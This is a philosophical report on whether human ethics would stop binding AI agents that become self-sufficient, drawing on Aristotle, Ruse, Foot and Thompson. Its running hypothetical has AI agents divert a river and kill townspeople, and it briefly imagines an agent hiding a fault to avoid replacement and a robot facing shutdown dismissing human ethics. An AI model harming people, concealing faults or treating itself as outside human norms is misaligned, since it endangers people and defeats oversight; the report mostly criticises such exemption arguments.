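# Whether human ethics stops applying to AI systems once they form their own ecological system

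## What the claim says, and what it would mean for ethics to stop applying

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are, what could make them true and whom they bind, leaving the question of which acts are right to normative ethics. Lu observed in *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) that metaethics has mostly studied human moral talk. Human ethics here means the norms that humans hold and argue about, such as those against killing, deceit and cruelty. These norms developed among beings who live together and depend on the same land and water. Some AI systems might one day sustain and reproduce themselves without people, and on one view human ethics would then stop applying to them.

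Suppose a company builds a population of AI agents to run a remote industrial site and then goes bankrupt. The agents keep operating without any supplies from humans. They run a solar field, machine their own spare parts, make their own chips and train the models that succeed them. They divert a river to cool a new plant, after predicting that the town downstream will lose its water. The wells fail, and some of the people who cannot leave in time die.

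If a mining firm had done this, almost everyone would call it a grave wrong. The people of the town are affected in the same way when AI agents do it, but the agents need nothing from them or from any other humans. Suppose that until last spring the agents still bought one lubricant from a human supplier, and that they have since learned to make it. If the claim is right, human norms applied to them while they bought the lubricant and no longer do. A defender can reasonably reply that separation comes by degrees and that the norms lose their force by degrees too, but must still explain why buying a lubricant should have any bearing on whether the norms apply.

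### The argument in three steps

Set out as an argument, the claim runs:

(1) Moral norms have force only among beings that share an ecological system.

(2) AI systems could form a separate ecological system of their own.

(3) So human moral norms would have no force for AI systems that had done so.

In this report, an ecological system is a set of interacting agents and the energy, materials and surroundings that sustain them. AI systems form their own when they run, repair and reproduce themselves without needing humans.

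The argument depends on what "share" means. The agents and the town draw on the same river. If beings share a system whenever they affect one another, as foxes and rabbits do, then the agents and the town share one, and premise (1) exempts no one. The argument reaches its conclusion only if sharing means something closer to needing one another. Premise (1) is then a much stronger claim, because it implies that being able to ruin a town does not by itself subject anyone to a norm against ruining it.

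The argument in this form is a reconstruction. It has no canonical statement, and the writers who come nearest to it rely on other grounds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) predicted the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought the era that followed would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds. This reason would apply equally to merged or shifting minds that ran on the human power grid. The failure of one frame also doesn't show that no other would fit. An article in the online magazine Mindplex imagines a superintelligent robot that is about to be switched off. The robot might reason that human ethical systems have served well enough but lack universal status. It would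 base this conclusion on human ignorance rather than on anything ecological.

Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong take a position closer to premise (1) in *What Is the Nature of Morality?*, a reply to critics. They held that moral imperatives "pertain to our particular species" and to no larger class of rational beings. They treat ethics as something like human ecology and do not discuss AI. However, they draw the boundary around the species, which would leave AI agents outside morality from the day they were made, even while they still depended on human suppliers. Ethics therefore could not *stop* applying when they became self-sufficient. Only a boundary drawn around the ecological system would allow ethics to apply to AI agents at first and stop applying later.

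The philosopher David Roden uses "disconnection" for a technological descendant of humanity coming to function outside the human network. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) cites a scene much like the opening case from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which autonomous software agents run an economy too fast for human minds to follow and grind up inhabited planets for more "productive" use. Stross can stipulate that this is dreadful because he is the author. Roden argues that people who actually met such beings might be in no position to judge them fairly, but that it would be irresponsible not to try, since their own technology would have brought the beings about. An earlier abstract (Roden, 2011) applies the worry to Kantian, liberal and virtue ethics alike. The worry is about knowledge, though, and a judgment can be true even if nobody is well placed to make it. Even if the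 worth of an alien life is hard to judge, the harm to a town left without water is fairly clear.

Other writers make only a more modest claim about the origins of human norms. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) says that the norms of human relationships developed while AI was largely absent, and that it is uncertain how far they carry over to AI. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that ethical systems formed when humans knew of only one species with sophisticated language and culture could fail badly when people first confront AI systems with a very different design. It expresses the hope that ethics will adapt, as physics did. Both papers give reasons to expect bad guidance from old norms and to revise them. Premise (1) goes further, because it implies that even a well-revised human norm would not apply to the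 agents at the river.

### Four things that "stops applying" can mean

The claim that ethics no longer applies to the agents may mean any of four things, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

On the first reading, which concerns truth, the sentence "the agents wronged the town" is no longer true. The drought would still be a disaster, as it would be if a landslide had blocked the river. The townspeople could call it bad, grieve over it and fight to undo it, but they could not truthfully accuse anyone of wronging them. This is the most radical reading, but it has less practical effect than one might expect, because people can act to prevent harm without thinking anyone is guilty of it, as they do when they build a dam to stop floods.

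Others mean that the agents have no reason to leave the river alone. That could be so even if the accusation is true. A pupil who runs in the corridor breaks the school's rule even if he has nothing to gain from keeping it. Philosophers disagree about whether morality is like a school rule in this respect. Some think that calling an act wrong implies a reason against it, and that the accusation can therefore be true only if the agents have a reason to leave the river alone.

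The claim could also mean that the agents are unmoved by ethics. That is a claim about their psychology, or whatever they have in place of one, and many humans have been unmoved by norms that plainly bound them. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral judgment and motivation are connected. Motivational internalism, as Lu defines it, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have at least some motivation against it. Externalism denies this necessary link. An externalist can allow that the agents know they are doing wrong and keep digging. An internalist will say that agents wholly without such motivation do not sincerely judge the digging wrong. Neither view affects the townspeople's judgment of the agents.

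Agents can also stay motivated to do something after they no longer have a reason to do it. Those whose training left them averse to killing people might go around every town they met for centuries, even if a philosopher could show that they had no reason to. The forum post *AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* bears on this question of motivation. It argues that human norms emerged because cooperation was beneficial, and that people should therefore keep AI systems in a working symbiosis with humans and prevent them from becoming self-sufficient. A person could follow that advice while believing that morality binds every agent. Even if the agents can be predicted not to care about morality, it takes a separate argument to show that they do no wrong.

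The last reading concerns what humans owe the AI agents. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whereas a moral agent is a being that moral norms can bind and that can answer for breaking them. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. If ethics stops applying in this last sense, the AI agents are not moral patients in relation to humans, and the townspeople may deceive them, dismantle them or wipe their memories without wronging them.

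It is hard to see how ecological separation alone could bring that about. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the established criteria for being a moral patient as sentience, being the "subject-of-a-life" and phenomenal consciousness (having subjective experience). These criteria concern what goes on inside a being, not who supplies its parts. If the agents can suffer, people who set out to retake the river still have a reason not to make them suffer needlessly. If these criteria are right and the agents meet none of them, humans owed them nothing even when the agents were still buying lubricant. Defending the claim in this sense requires a theory that ties moral standing to dependence or membership.

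### Realism, relativism and norms that bind regardless

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Most realists would probably say that the agents wronged the town and that their supply chain is irrelevant. But realism does not guarantee this answer. Flanagan and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Railton: oxygen is poisonous to anaerobic bacteria, whatever anyone thinks, but not to humans, who need it. If wrongness were a fact of that sort, moral facts could be objective and still hold for one kind of being and not for another.

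Moral relativism holds that moral claims are true or binding only relative to a group, culture or kind. Read as a claim about truth, the claim under discussion is a form of relativism that defines the group in an unusual way, as those who keep one another going. Suppose the agents have their own moral code, and it praises whoever secures cooling water. Lu argues that this would not show relativism to be true, because it is compatible with universalism, the view that some moral claims are true for everyone. Two parties can disagree about nearly everything because one of them is badly mistaken. Getting from "their code permits it" to "they did no wrong" requires relativism as a premise, and specifically a relativism on which the standards of the one who acts decide the matter. If the standards of the one who judges decide it, the townspeople's claim that the agents wronged them is true.

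A categorical norm binds an agent regardless of what the agent wants. "Boil the water if you want to stay healthy" is hypothetical, since it doesn't apply to someone indifferent to health, whereas "do not poison the well" is supposed to apply even to that person. Flanagan and colleagues think that moral imperatives are categorical in everyday use but ultimately hypothetical, because they depend on background facts that speakers take for granted. On their account, morality guides and motivates people through its relation to human needs for safety, friendship, reciprocity and belonging, and it could not do so without such facts about *Homo sapiens*. The most important moral judgments still apply to a particular person regardless of his own desires, even if he is callous, because they are based on needs that *most* humans have. A defender of premise (1) would like to argue from a different case,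 in which a whole population never had those needs.

None of this matters unless the agents are moral agents, which can wrong others in a way that a flooding river cannot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) notes that normative ethics generally assumes a human agent who is able to be a moral agent, and that it is far from settled whether an artificial entity can be one. Lu proposes a lower threshold, under which an AI system has an ethics of its own when it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them on reflection. In Lu's view, current systems do none of this. Lu says that whether a system that did would also be a moral agent depends on what autonomy requires, and that probably no AI qualifies if autonomy requires a felt sense of freedom.

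Whether the agents at the river were ever moral agents matters to the claim itself, because ethics can stop applying only to something it once applied to. If they were never moral agents, they did not wrong the town, but they would not have wronged it a year earlier either, so their independence explains nothing. The case properly tests the claim only if ethics bound the agents while they still depended on humans, so it is best to suppose that it did.

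### Form of life and life form

Either a *form of life* or a *life form* might take the place of the ecological system in premise (1), and the two are different. A form of life, in Ludwig Wittgenstein's sense, is the shared practices, needs and reactions against which a community's concepts make sense. For example, the concept of promising makes sense only where people rely on one another's word and resent being let down. A life form, as the philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot use the term, is the kind of living thing an individual is, with its characteristic way of living. A wolf that will not hunt with the pack is defective by the standard of its life form, even though wolves have no concept of defect.

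AI agents have never had the human life form, but they might have taken part in a human form of life if they learned human language and spent years making contracts, apologising and assigning blame. They could keep up those practices after they stopped needing human suppliers. At the river, for example, they might debate in plain English whether the diversion is fair to the town, and then vote. So their life form would differ from the human one before any ecological separation, and separation would not be enough to give them a different form of life, at least not straight away. An argument that ties moral norms to a life form or a form of life needs a further step before it supports a claim about ecology.

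### The beast and the god

Aristotle made a related claim in the fourth century BC. In *The Polis, from Politics* (*Politics* I.2), he argued that an isolated human being is not self-sufficient and so is related to the city as a part is to a whole. Anyone who cannot live in society, or is self-sufficient and has no need to, must be "either a beast or a god", and is no part of a city. Aristotle also calls justice the bond of men in cities. If "city" is replaced with "ecological system", these remarks together come close to premise (1), because they imply that justice holds the system's members together and that the self-sufficient are not members.

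Aristotle still condemns the outsider. He says that a human being cut off from law and justice is the worst of all animals, the most unholy and the most savage, and is more dangerous for being born with weapons that intelligence can turn to the worst ends. This judges the outcast by standards he has left behind, which fits a creature that is political by nature and has gone wrong. Aristotle leaves open whether the same judgment would fit a god, who never needed the city. The agents at the river partly resemble both, since humans made them and they now get along without humans.

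Aristotle thinks a shared sense of justice, as well as need, holds a city together. Humans are more political than bees, he says, because speech lets them set out what is just and unjust, and an association of living beings with a sense of justice makes a family and a city. Agents that argue in English about fairness may meet that condition, if they count as living beings, even though they fail the condition of need. The beast and the god are also solitary figures, while the agents are a population. Aristotle says a city forms when several villages join in a community large enough to be nearly or quite self-sufficing. By that standard the agents look less like a god than like a second city upstream, and his remark about beasts and gods does not settle what one city owes another.

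## The case that ethics belongs to human ecology

In *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong hold that moral norms are for helping human beings live well, alone and together. They conclude that normative ethics is part of human ecology, the study of what makes people and groups thrive in particular natural and social surroundings. Getting from this view to premise (1) and to a conclusion about AI takes several more steps.

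### What moralities do

Flanagan and colleagues are naturalists about ethics. They think nobody should justify a norm by appeal to a god or a faculty of pure reason, and that moral philosophy should draw on what psychology, biology and anthropology find out about people. One part of their inquiry explains how humans came to think and feel as they do about right and wrong. Humans lived in communities whose members depended on one another but clashed over goods, work and rank, and shared norms made cooperation worthwhile despite these clashes. Norms also settle conflicts within a person, such as whether to care for a sick parent or take a job abroad. The other part evaluates norms by how well they serve needs such as peace, security and friendship.

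They accept David Hume's point that no one can deduce what ought to be from facts alone, so they do not claim that the evaluation follows logically from the history. They say moral knowledge resembles engineering, which also relies more on experience than on proof, and yet nobody doubts that there are better and worse ways to build a bridge.

More than one morality can pass this test, a view Wong calls pluralistic relativism. Flanagan and colleagues compare a Confucian community that ranks social harmony very high with a community that puts individual rights first. Each community's code can settle its members' conflicts, but only by excluding the other's priorities, because a code that accepted everything would give no guidance. Some moral claims are therefore true for one community and not for the other. Human nature limits which moralities can be adequate. None can demand behaviour that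 no human has any inclination towards, and a practice such as slavery may go unnoticed as an evil for some time but still poison human relations within a few generations.

Flanagan and colleagues also expect moralities to change. People build their own niches, the niches reshape what people want, and the morality that manages those wants changes too. A defender of premise (1) will welcome this, since it allows norms to stop applying over time. But they add that a community's niche only helps explain why it has its norms, and doesn't make them correct. Norms are correct because of their place in a working moral system that rules out the alternatives. By that test, learning to make a lubricant doesn't change which norms are correct for the agents at the river until they have a moral system of their own. If they still argue in English about fairness to the town, they may be working within a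 human one.

### Species and bacteria

Flanagan and colleagues made their remark that moral imperatives pertain to our species in a reply to the commentators William Casebeer, Peter Railton and Michael Ruse. They were answering the old demand that a moral rule must bind all rational beings. Casebeer had discussed the collapse of the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Flanagan and colleagues infer from this that nobody can establish by definition that morality binds every rational being. They would rather treat morality as the subject of an evolving theory, which has to fit the social sciences and what history and literature record of moral life.

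Railton's comparison with oxygen and anaerobic bacteria fits this approach, because being poisonous is a relation between a gas and an organism, and Flanagan and colleagues think some moral facts may be relations too. But the comparison supports the claim about AI less than it seems to. Oxygen kills the bacteria whether it came from a plant or a leaking cylinder, and the town needs its river whoever diverts the water. The bacteria's vulnerability doesn't determine who has to keep oxygen away from them. The claim about AI requires a different relation, between a norm and whoever breaks it, so that the norm applies only to beings with certain needs.

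### Bees, termites and aliens

The best-known example of the evolutionary version of this view comes from Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin argued that if people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought these people would still have a conscience, but very different beliefs about right and wrong.

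In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson try to explain how natural selection produced moral feeling. They start from two ways in which selection can favour cooperation. An animal that helps its relatives helps to spread the genes it shares with them (kin selection), and an animal that helps a stranger may get help back later (reciprocal altruism). In humans, they argue, selection produced cooperation through "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in how a mind develops that incline people towards some choices and away from others. One of these biases is the feeling that cooperation is right, which leads people to cooperate.

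Ruse and Wilson's best evidence concerns colour words and has little to do with morality. Speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart of the spectrum, and the words clustered around blue, green, yellow and red. Researchers then taught invented colour terms to volunteers among the Dani of New Guinea, whose own colour vocabulary was very small. Volunteers whose terms matched the four clusters learned about twice as quickly as those whose terms fell between them. The moral example is sibling incest. Children who grow up in close contact before the age of about six rarely form strong sexual bonds with one another later, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim. Ruse and Wilson think that taboos reinforce this inhibition. One taboo is a narrow basis for a theory of all morality, and they concede that mental development was still poorly understood.

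If the theory is right, they say, intelligent species with different histories will probably have different ethical premises. They imagine aliens who consider cannibalism, incest and parricide highly moral. In *Evolutionary Ethics*, Ruse (1986) gives the example of termites, which eat one another's faeces to replace the vital gut parasites they lose when they moult. Humans with that biology might count the practice among their highest duties. Ruse had raised the question of alien morality a year earlier in *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* (1985). The philosopher Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, accepts that morality evolved but argues that a radically different moral system is impossible.

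Even if Ruse and Wilson are right, nearly all these examples concern how members of a species treat one another. Darwin's bees kill their own brothers, and the aliens eat their own kind. The agents at the river, however, harm members of a different kind. Even if a species had very strange duties towards its own members, it would not follow that it may treat outsiders however it likes.

### Why Ruse ends in scepticism

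Ruse concludes from these facts that ethics has no objective foundation, a position he calls ethical scepticism. He does not deny that people have moral beliefs or argue that they should give them up. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, asks the reader to imagine two universes that are identical except that one contains an objective morality. Humans evolve in both and come to believe that they should love their neighbours. The objective morality has made no difference to what anyone believes or does, so Ruse calls it redundant, and he thinks a redundant objective morality is a contradiction in terms. Evolution might even have led people to believe the opposite of what was truly right, and they would have had no way to find out. The philosopher Sharon Street later used a related idea to pose a dilemma for moral realists.

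A moral realist might object that few people think arithmetic is an illusion, even though Ruse himself says that ancestors who believed two and two make four had more surviving offspring than those who believed they make five. Ruse could reply that sums had to be right to be useful, whereas believing in a duty to one's neighbour helps people cooperate whether or not the duty exists. The argument then depends on whether moral truth could help explain why moral beliefs were useful, which evolutionary theory alone does not decide.

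Flanagan and colleagues accept most of Ruse's biology and agree that no moral imperative binds every rational being, but they disagree with him about what follows. Ruse thinks that a moral claim implies that it is objectively binding, so morality involves an illusion if nothing is objectively binding. Flanagan and colleagues think that only one tradition of moral philosophy required moral claims to be objectively binding, and that people can drop this requirement and still make moral claims, many of them true.

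Ruse also disagrees with Flanagan and colleagues about why people heed moral norms. Ruse thinks people heed them because they believe morality is objective, and that cooperation would collapse without this belief. Flanagan and colleagues answer that if biology had given people such powerful moral dispositions, it would be much easier to bring up good children. They argue that communities have to cultivate some natural tendencies and rework others, and that communities succeed in this because the norms meet needs people already have.

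The difference matters for AI. If Ruse is right, no objective norm ever bound the agents at the river, even while they were buying lubricant, so becoming independent could not free them from one. Nor would any have bound a human mining firm. The view that ethics applies to AI systems at first and later stops requires norms that really hold for somebody, so it fits better with the account Flanagan and colleagues give.

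### From human needs to AI agents

An argument from their view to AI would go like this:

(1) Moral norms hold among humans because they answer to needs that most humans have.

(2) These needs are contingent, and creatures with different needs would need different norms.

(3) AI agents that can be copied, have no childhood and do not eat lack many human needs.

(4) So a morality that suited these agents would differ from human morality.

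(5) So human norms do not bind them.

Step (1) comes from Flanagan and colleagues, and step (2) follows closely from what they say about needs and niches. The remaining steps extend the argument to AI, which Flanagan and colleagues do not do.

Food makes the least difference in step (3). The agents need power, cooling and spare parts, all of which can run short, so the agents can hoard them and steal them from one another. They would therefore have a use for rules about property and sharing.

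Childhood probably matters more. Ruse argues that human children need so much care that parents would not keep providing it out of affection alone, and that they also need a sense of duty. He suspects that the two evolved together, as longer childhoods favoured a stronger moral sense, which in turn allowed longer childhoods. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* reports a related idea from the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, that a long childhood requires pair-bonds and helpers besides the parents, and that these shape human moral perception. An agent that starts work as a finished copy needs no parents, though it may have had something like an upbringing if training gave its original version the habits that parents and teachers give a child.

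Copying AI agents raises strange ethical questions. Deleting an agent that has a recent backup might be more like making someone forget a day than like killing a person. If an agent makes a promise and is then copied, it is unclear which copy has to keep the promise. Copies with the same aims might have few conflicts for a morality to settle, although two copies with different jobs could still compete for the same electricity.

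Such a population might have no morality at all, like the imaginary "superbrains" Ruse describes, which calculate the costs and benefits of every exchange. He says they would be neither moral nor immoral, because they would feel no obligation. Or the population might keep a largely human morality without having human needs. Ruse and Wilson consider a blank-slate species, the organic equivalent of an all-purpose computer, that could take up any moral rule. They deny that humans are anything like it. But AI systems trained on human writing could pick up human moral habits without the biology behind them, and the inference from (3) to (4) depends on the assumption that they would not keep those habits.

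The argument also has the same timing problem as a boundary drawn around the species. The agents at the river never had a childhood or ate food, so those facts can't explain why human ethics would stop applying to them when they became independent. Independence removed only one relevant need, their need for human help. If that need is what matters, the argument is about dependence, and food and childhood are irrelevant.

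Evolutionary reasoning can also support a distinction between evolved and constructed agents. Evolved creatures look after themselves and their kin because selection favoured ancestors that did. A constructed agent has no such history. Its makers give it its aims, and competent makers would choose aims that served their own. On this reasoning, a well-made AI system keeps to human ethics regardless of where its parts come from, and agents that leave a town without water are a failed product.

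But "ought" in this argument has an engineer's meaning, as in "the beam ought to be thicker if the bridge is to survive a gale." It refers to what the makers should build to get what they want, and leaves open whether any norm binds the agent they have built. The line between built and evolved agents may not last either. If independent agents copied themselves with small variations and competed for power, selection would begin to act on them, and after enough generations they would be evolved agents too. Ecological separation could therefore change what the agents want, but that change would not by itself release them from a norm.

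### Where a norm came from and whom it binds

One objection to step (5) is that a norm's origin does not determine how widely it applies. People may have first counted to keep track of sheep and grain, but arithmetic also holds for galaxies. Likewise, norms against killing may have spread because they helped bands of humans survive, and yet still bind anything able to follow them.

Ruse discusses a similar objection, which he had once made himself, about whether moral claims are true at all. According to this objection, kindness may have helped early humans survive, but whether people really have a duty to be kind is a separate question, and treating the two as the same confuses causes with reasons.

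Ruse answers with the example of parents who turned to spiritualism after losing sons in the First World War and received Ouija board messages that all was well. Once we have explained why grieving parents would receive such a message, we don't need to ask what justifies it. Ruse thinks the same is true of moral beliefs, except that nearly everyone shares them. However, the explanation satisfies us because we already doubt that the dead send messages. In the moral case, the corresponding doubt has to come from the argument about the two universes, so Ruse's answer is no stronger than that argument. His answer also doesn't distinguish humans from AI agents, because it would undermine the objective authority of moral norms for both.

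Flanagan and colleagues can accept the objection. They say that Immanuel Kant's Lutheran upbringing helps explain how he reached his moral insights but does not justify them. They add that someone who behaves well only because they believe in Santa Claus should keep behaving well, for other reasons, after learning that he does not exist. Their case for tying norms to human beings rests on what the norms do for people now.

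Present function can limit the scope of a rule. A dose of paracetamol that is safe for an adult human can kill a cat because a cat's body handles the drug differently, not because pharmacists had humans in mind when they worked out the dose. A defender of step (5) could say that moral norms are like doses, correct for one kind of body but not for another. To apply this to the river, the defender must show that whatever makes it wrong to dry out a town is a fact about the wrongdoer. But the obvious candidate, that the people in the town need water, is a fact about the townspeople.

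### Judging those who do not share the need

A norm that serves human needs may condemn what outsiders do to humans. A village that forbids poisoning its well would protect itself badly if it exempted strangers. Two remarks by Flanagan and colleagues favour this reading. They say that what is good depends a great deal on the particular community, but that when one community interacts with others, the others "get a say". They also insist that a tolerant person can still identify and resist evil. If this extends to AI, humans have a say in what AI systems do to them.

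A defender of the claim can answer that these remarks are about human communities, whose members share basic needs even when they rank those needs differently. On this view, moral language works by shaping desires that people already have, so it would be pointless to reproach agents that have none of those desires.

This answer is good if the purpose of a moral judgment is to persuade the wrongdoer. But people also use moral judgments to decide among themselves whom to trust, whom to stop and who deserves compensation. Ruse describes how people treat those who take help and never return it. They may dismiss such a person as sick or a monster, no longer a moral agent, or they may punish him and say he had an obligation to help. The first response treats him rather like the flood, while the second holds him to a norm he has shown no sign of caring about.

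Flanagan and colleagues side with the second response in the case of a callous human being, arguing that most humans have the needs behind the norm. But it isn't obvious why other people's needs should make the norm apply to a callous man. If it applies to him because it exists to protect those people, then it also applies to the agents at the river, who endanger the same people in the same way. If it applies to him because he is a human being like them, then belonging to a kind matters morally, and the facts about needs have not explained why.

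## The case that norms come from a kind's way of living

Neo-Aristotelian naturalists try to explain why belonging to a kind should matter morally. People often judge living things by the standard of their kind, as when a vet examines a dog's hip or a gardener worries about a fern. These philosophers hold that moral judgments about a person's will are of the same sort. On their view, the norm against cruelty applies to a callous man much as the standard for human eyesight applies to a man born blind. The main books are Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008), Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001), Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) and Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999).

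If ethical standards come from a kind's way of living, a different standard might apply to AI agents of another kind, and draining a town's river might not be a failing in them.

### How a kind sets a standard

The narrator of a wildlife film says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, while the screen shows a particular bobcat with three. If those cubs die, the crew can film another family in the summer without misleading anyone, because the narration is not about those cubs. In *The Representation of Life*, the first part of *Life and Action*, Thompson calls the narrator's sentences natural historical judgments, which have the form "the S is (or has, or does) F", where S is a life form.

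Such a sentence doesn't report what most members of the kind do. "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true, though most mayflies die long before they can breed. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, imagines a naturalist who discovers a jellyfish, the umbrella jelly, and writes that its egg becomes a polyp and then an adult. The adult lays hundreds of eggs and the population stays roughly level, so only a tiny fraction of eggs can complete these stages. Adding "other things being equal" doesn't capture the sentence's meaning either. Bobcat cubs die if their mother leaves them and grow if she nurses them, and nobody can say whether the leaving or the nursing counts as interference without already knowing that bobcats nurse their young.

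Thompson thinks nobody can describe an organism as alive without relying, at least tacitly, on sentences of this form. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but growth or maintenance in a human being, and examining the dividing cell more closely won't show which it is. Judgments of defect also depend on the life form. The naturalist mistakes her first umbrella jelly for a species she already knows and thinks it is badly deformed. After finding a reef full of them, she realises that the first one was healthy and that she had judged it by the wrong standard.

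Thompson's rule for getting from the kind to a judgment about the individual is short:

(1) The S does F.

(2) This S does not do F.

(3) So this S is defective in that it does not do F.

Thompson compares it with a rule for oddness, which counts an individual as odd if it lacks what most of its kind have. If someone asks what the majority's habits have to do with this individual, he answers, "Not much, really." He thinks a life form has everything to do with the individual, because we already needed the life form to say what the individual was doing.

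Foot applies the rule only to features that matter to how the creature lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) gives her example of a blue tit that lacks the blue patch on its head but lives perfectly well, and so has no defect. A peacock without a bright tail is defective because the tail has a function. Land (2019) points out that it isn't clear what Foot means by a function. Hursthouse is more explicit about what the features are for, evaluating social animals by how well they are equipped for four ends: their own survival, the continuance of their species, their characteristic enjoyments and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of their group.

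### The wolf and the promise-breaker

Wolves hunt together, so a wolf that eats from every kill but never joins the hunt is defective in that respect. It may still be well fed, because a defect need not harm the animal that has it (Levy 2009). A honeybee that doesn't dance is also defective, although the harm is to the hive. Levy adds that these judgments depend on the general role a trait plays in the life of the species. A slow deer is defective even on a day when a swift one runs into a trap, and the idle wolf is defective even if the rest of the pack comes home injured.

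Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it by Friday, but when Friday comes he doesn't see the promise as any reason to pay. Because human beings treat a promise as a reason to act, he is defective as a human being, in his will rather than in his eyes or legs.

The first step needs support, because someone could just as easily say that human beings break promises. Foot supports it by arguing that promise-keeping is an "Aristotelian necessity", something without which the good of a kind cannot come about. People pursue nearly all their ends among others who can help or hinder them, and they would achieve little if nobody's word could be trusted. Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, cites Foot's view that people with the virtues recognise a promise, or a neighbour's need, as a powerful reason for acting. But Foot also says that keeping a promise is not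 always rational.

The man can answer for his failing in a way the wolf cannot. Foot writes that animals go for the good thing they see, whereas human beings "go for what they see as good". Bad eyesight is usually bad luck, but a person's bad will is his own, and others can blame him for it.

Foot rejects some critics' reading of her as judging people by survival and reproduction. She says that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them is not. In a late essay she discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who accepted execution rather than serve in the SS, and argues that any theory of rationality that makes his choice look doubtful is a bad one.

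### Immoralism about the Martians

Foot's standard is a human one. Thompson says the kind that matters is "human", not "person" or "rational being", and that it excludes even "twin humans", creatures exactly like people who evolved separately on a planet exactly like Earth. In his view, people have no more insight into what counts as a reason for action among Martians than into what would make for good Martian eyesight.

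Plato's characters Thrasymachus and Callicles argued that justice is a mere convention and that taking it seriously is a vice. Foot and Hursthouse deny this about human beings, but Thompson suggests that they should "confess to immoralism about the Martians" and grant that Callicles might be exactly right about some other intelligent kind. In an appendix on Foot, he describes other possible kinds. Members of one might reason only about how to get what they already want, without failing to meet any further standard. For members of another, long-term prudence might count as a reason but fairness would not.

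Thompson's position is the closest this tradition comes to the claim about AI. If he is right, a Martian who cheats may have nothing wrong with its will, which is a stronger claim than that alien creatures might behave badly.

### An imagined kind of AI agent

Suppose the agents at the river have lasted several hundred generations, and a naturalist is writing their natural history. She records that the river agent copies itself when power is plentiful, divides a job among its copies, reports faults to the agents that rely on its output, and shuts itself down once a successor has passed inspection. One agent hides a failing pump because it doesn't want to be replaced. By Thompson's rule, it is defective in that respect, like the wolf that stays behind.

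Some human virtues would be of little use in such a life. In a 1978 essay, Foot argued that virtues correct human tendencies that make it hard to act well. Courage corrects excessive fear, temperance corrects appetite, and charity makes up for people caring less about others' good than about their own. An agent that feels no pain and has a backup in another building may have no fear that needs correcting. It would not need temperance about food, drink or sex, but it might hoard electricity, so it could still need something like temperance.

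MacIntyre's book also argues that human beings need virtues of giving and receiving, because everyone begins as an infant, most people fall ill and many grow frail, and at those times they need care they may never repay. These virtues are a generosity that doesn't keep track of what is owed and the ability to accept help without resentment. They seem to lose their basis in a kind with no infancy, illness or fixed lifespan, though how completely depends on how its members are engineered. An agent with corrupted memory, for example, may be unable to diagnose itself, and it would then need another agent to repair it without expecting anything back.

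Norms of truthfulness and promise-keeping would probably still apply to AI systems. No agent can check every reading it acts on, and one false temperature report could ruin a batch of chips. Agents that divide a long job among themselves need to know that the others will do their share. Foot's argument for keeping human promises applies here almost unchanged, because it relies on cooperation among beings that cannot watch one another all the time, not on childhood or hunger.

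The agents might also need virtues that humans have no name for. A system that learns by being scored may tend to pursue a high score even when that makes its work worse, and a population of such systems would need a firm disposition against doing so.

So far, every sentence in the natural history concerns how the agents treat one another. An agent could honestly report every fault while helping to divert the river. The natural history needs a further sentence to settle whether the diversion is itself a defect, and it is hard to see how the naturalist could establish that sentence. She can't do so by counting cases, because these judgments aren't statistical. If the agents have drained forty towns, that might be how they live or a vice that has spread among them.

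This difficulty arises even for human beings. Schwartz argues that people don't know human nature well enough for Foot's account to settle moral disputes on its own. Thompson answers the difficulty by arguing that human beings know some facts about their life form through their own thinking and acting, without observing specimens. That doesn't help a human naturalist at the river, who knows the agents only from outside. She would have equally little basis for saying either that the agents do wrong by their own standards or that they don't.

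### Whether artefacts have a life form

The agents may not have a life form at all. Foot says that natural goodness is "attributable only to living things themselves and to their parts, characteristics, and operations". She contrasts it with secondary goodness, which depends on somebody else's purposes. In Schwartz's example, deep roots are good in an oak because of how oaks live, but spreading branches that give people a shady place to sit are good only in the secondary way. A pump or a thermostat has only secondary goodness.

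Thompson distinguishes devices and techniques from life forms by what makes descriptions of them true. A carburettor mixes air and fuel, and a tanner's lye-bath is meant to harden the leather. Such descriptions can be true only if somebody has made judgments of this kind about the device or technique, since a technique that nobody has ever thought of is only a possible one. Many life forms, however, exist without anyone recognising them.

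By this test, the agents were artefacts when the company installed them. Their status after the bankruptcy is less clear. If they redesign themselves on purpose, someone still makes the judgments, though it is now one of the agents. If selection starts acting on their copies, they will acquire traits that nobody planned or noticed, and sentences about those traits will look much more like natural history.

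AI systems may have norms that come from their own way of living even though they were designed. Thompson says that even if God created an animal in order to have plenty of pink fur along the shores of the Monongahela, this would not affect what anything in that animal's life is for. He says the same of natural selection, because judgments about what an organism's parts do for it are not hypotheses about the past. But he says in a note that he knows of no way for nature to realise a life form except through a system that includes reproduction. Agents that build their own successors would meet that condition, while a single machine that ran forever might not.

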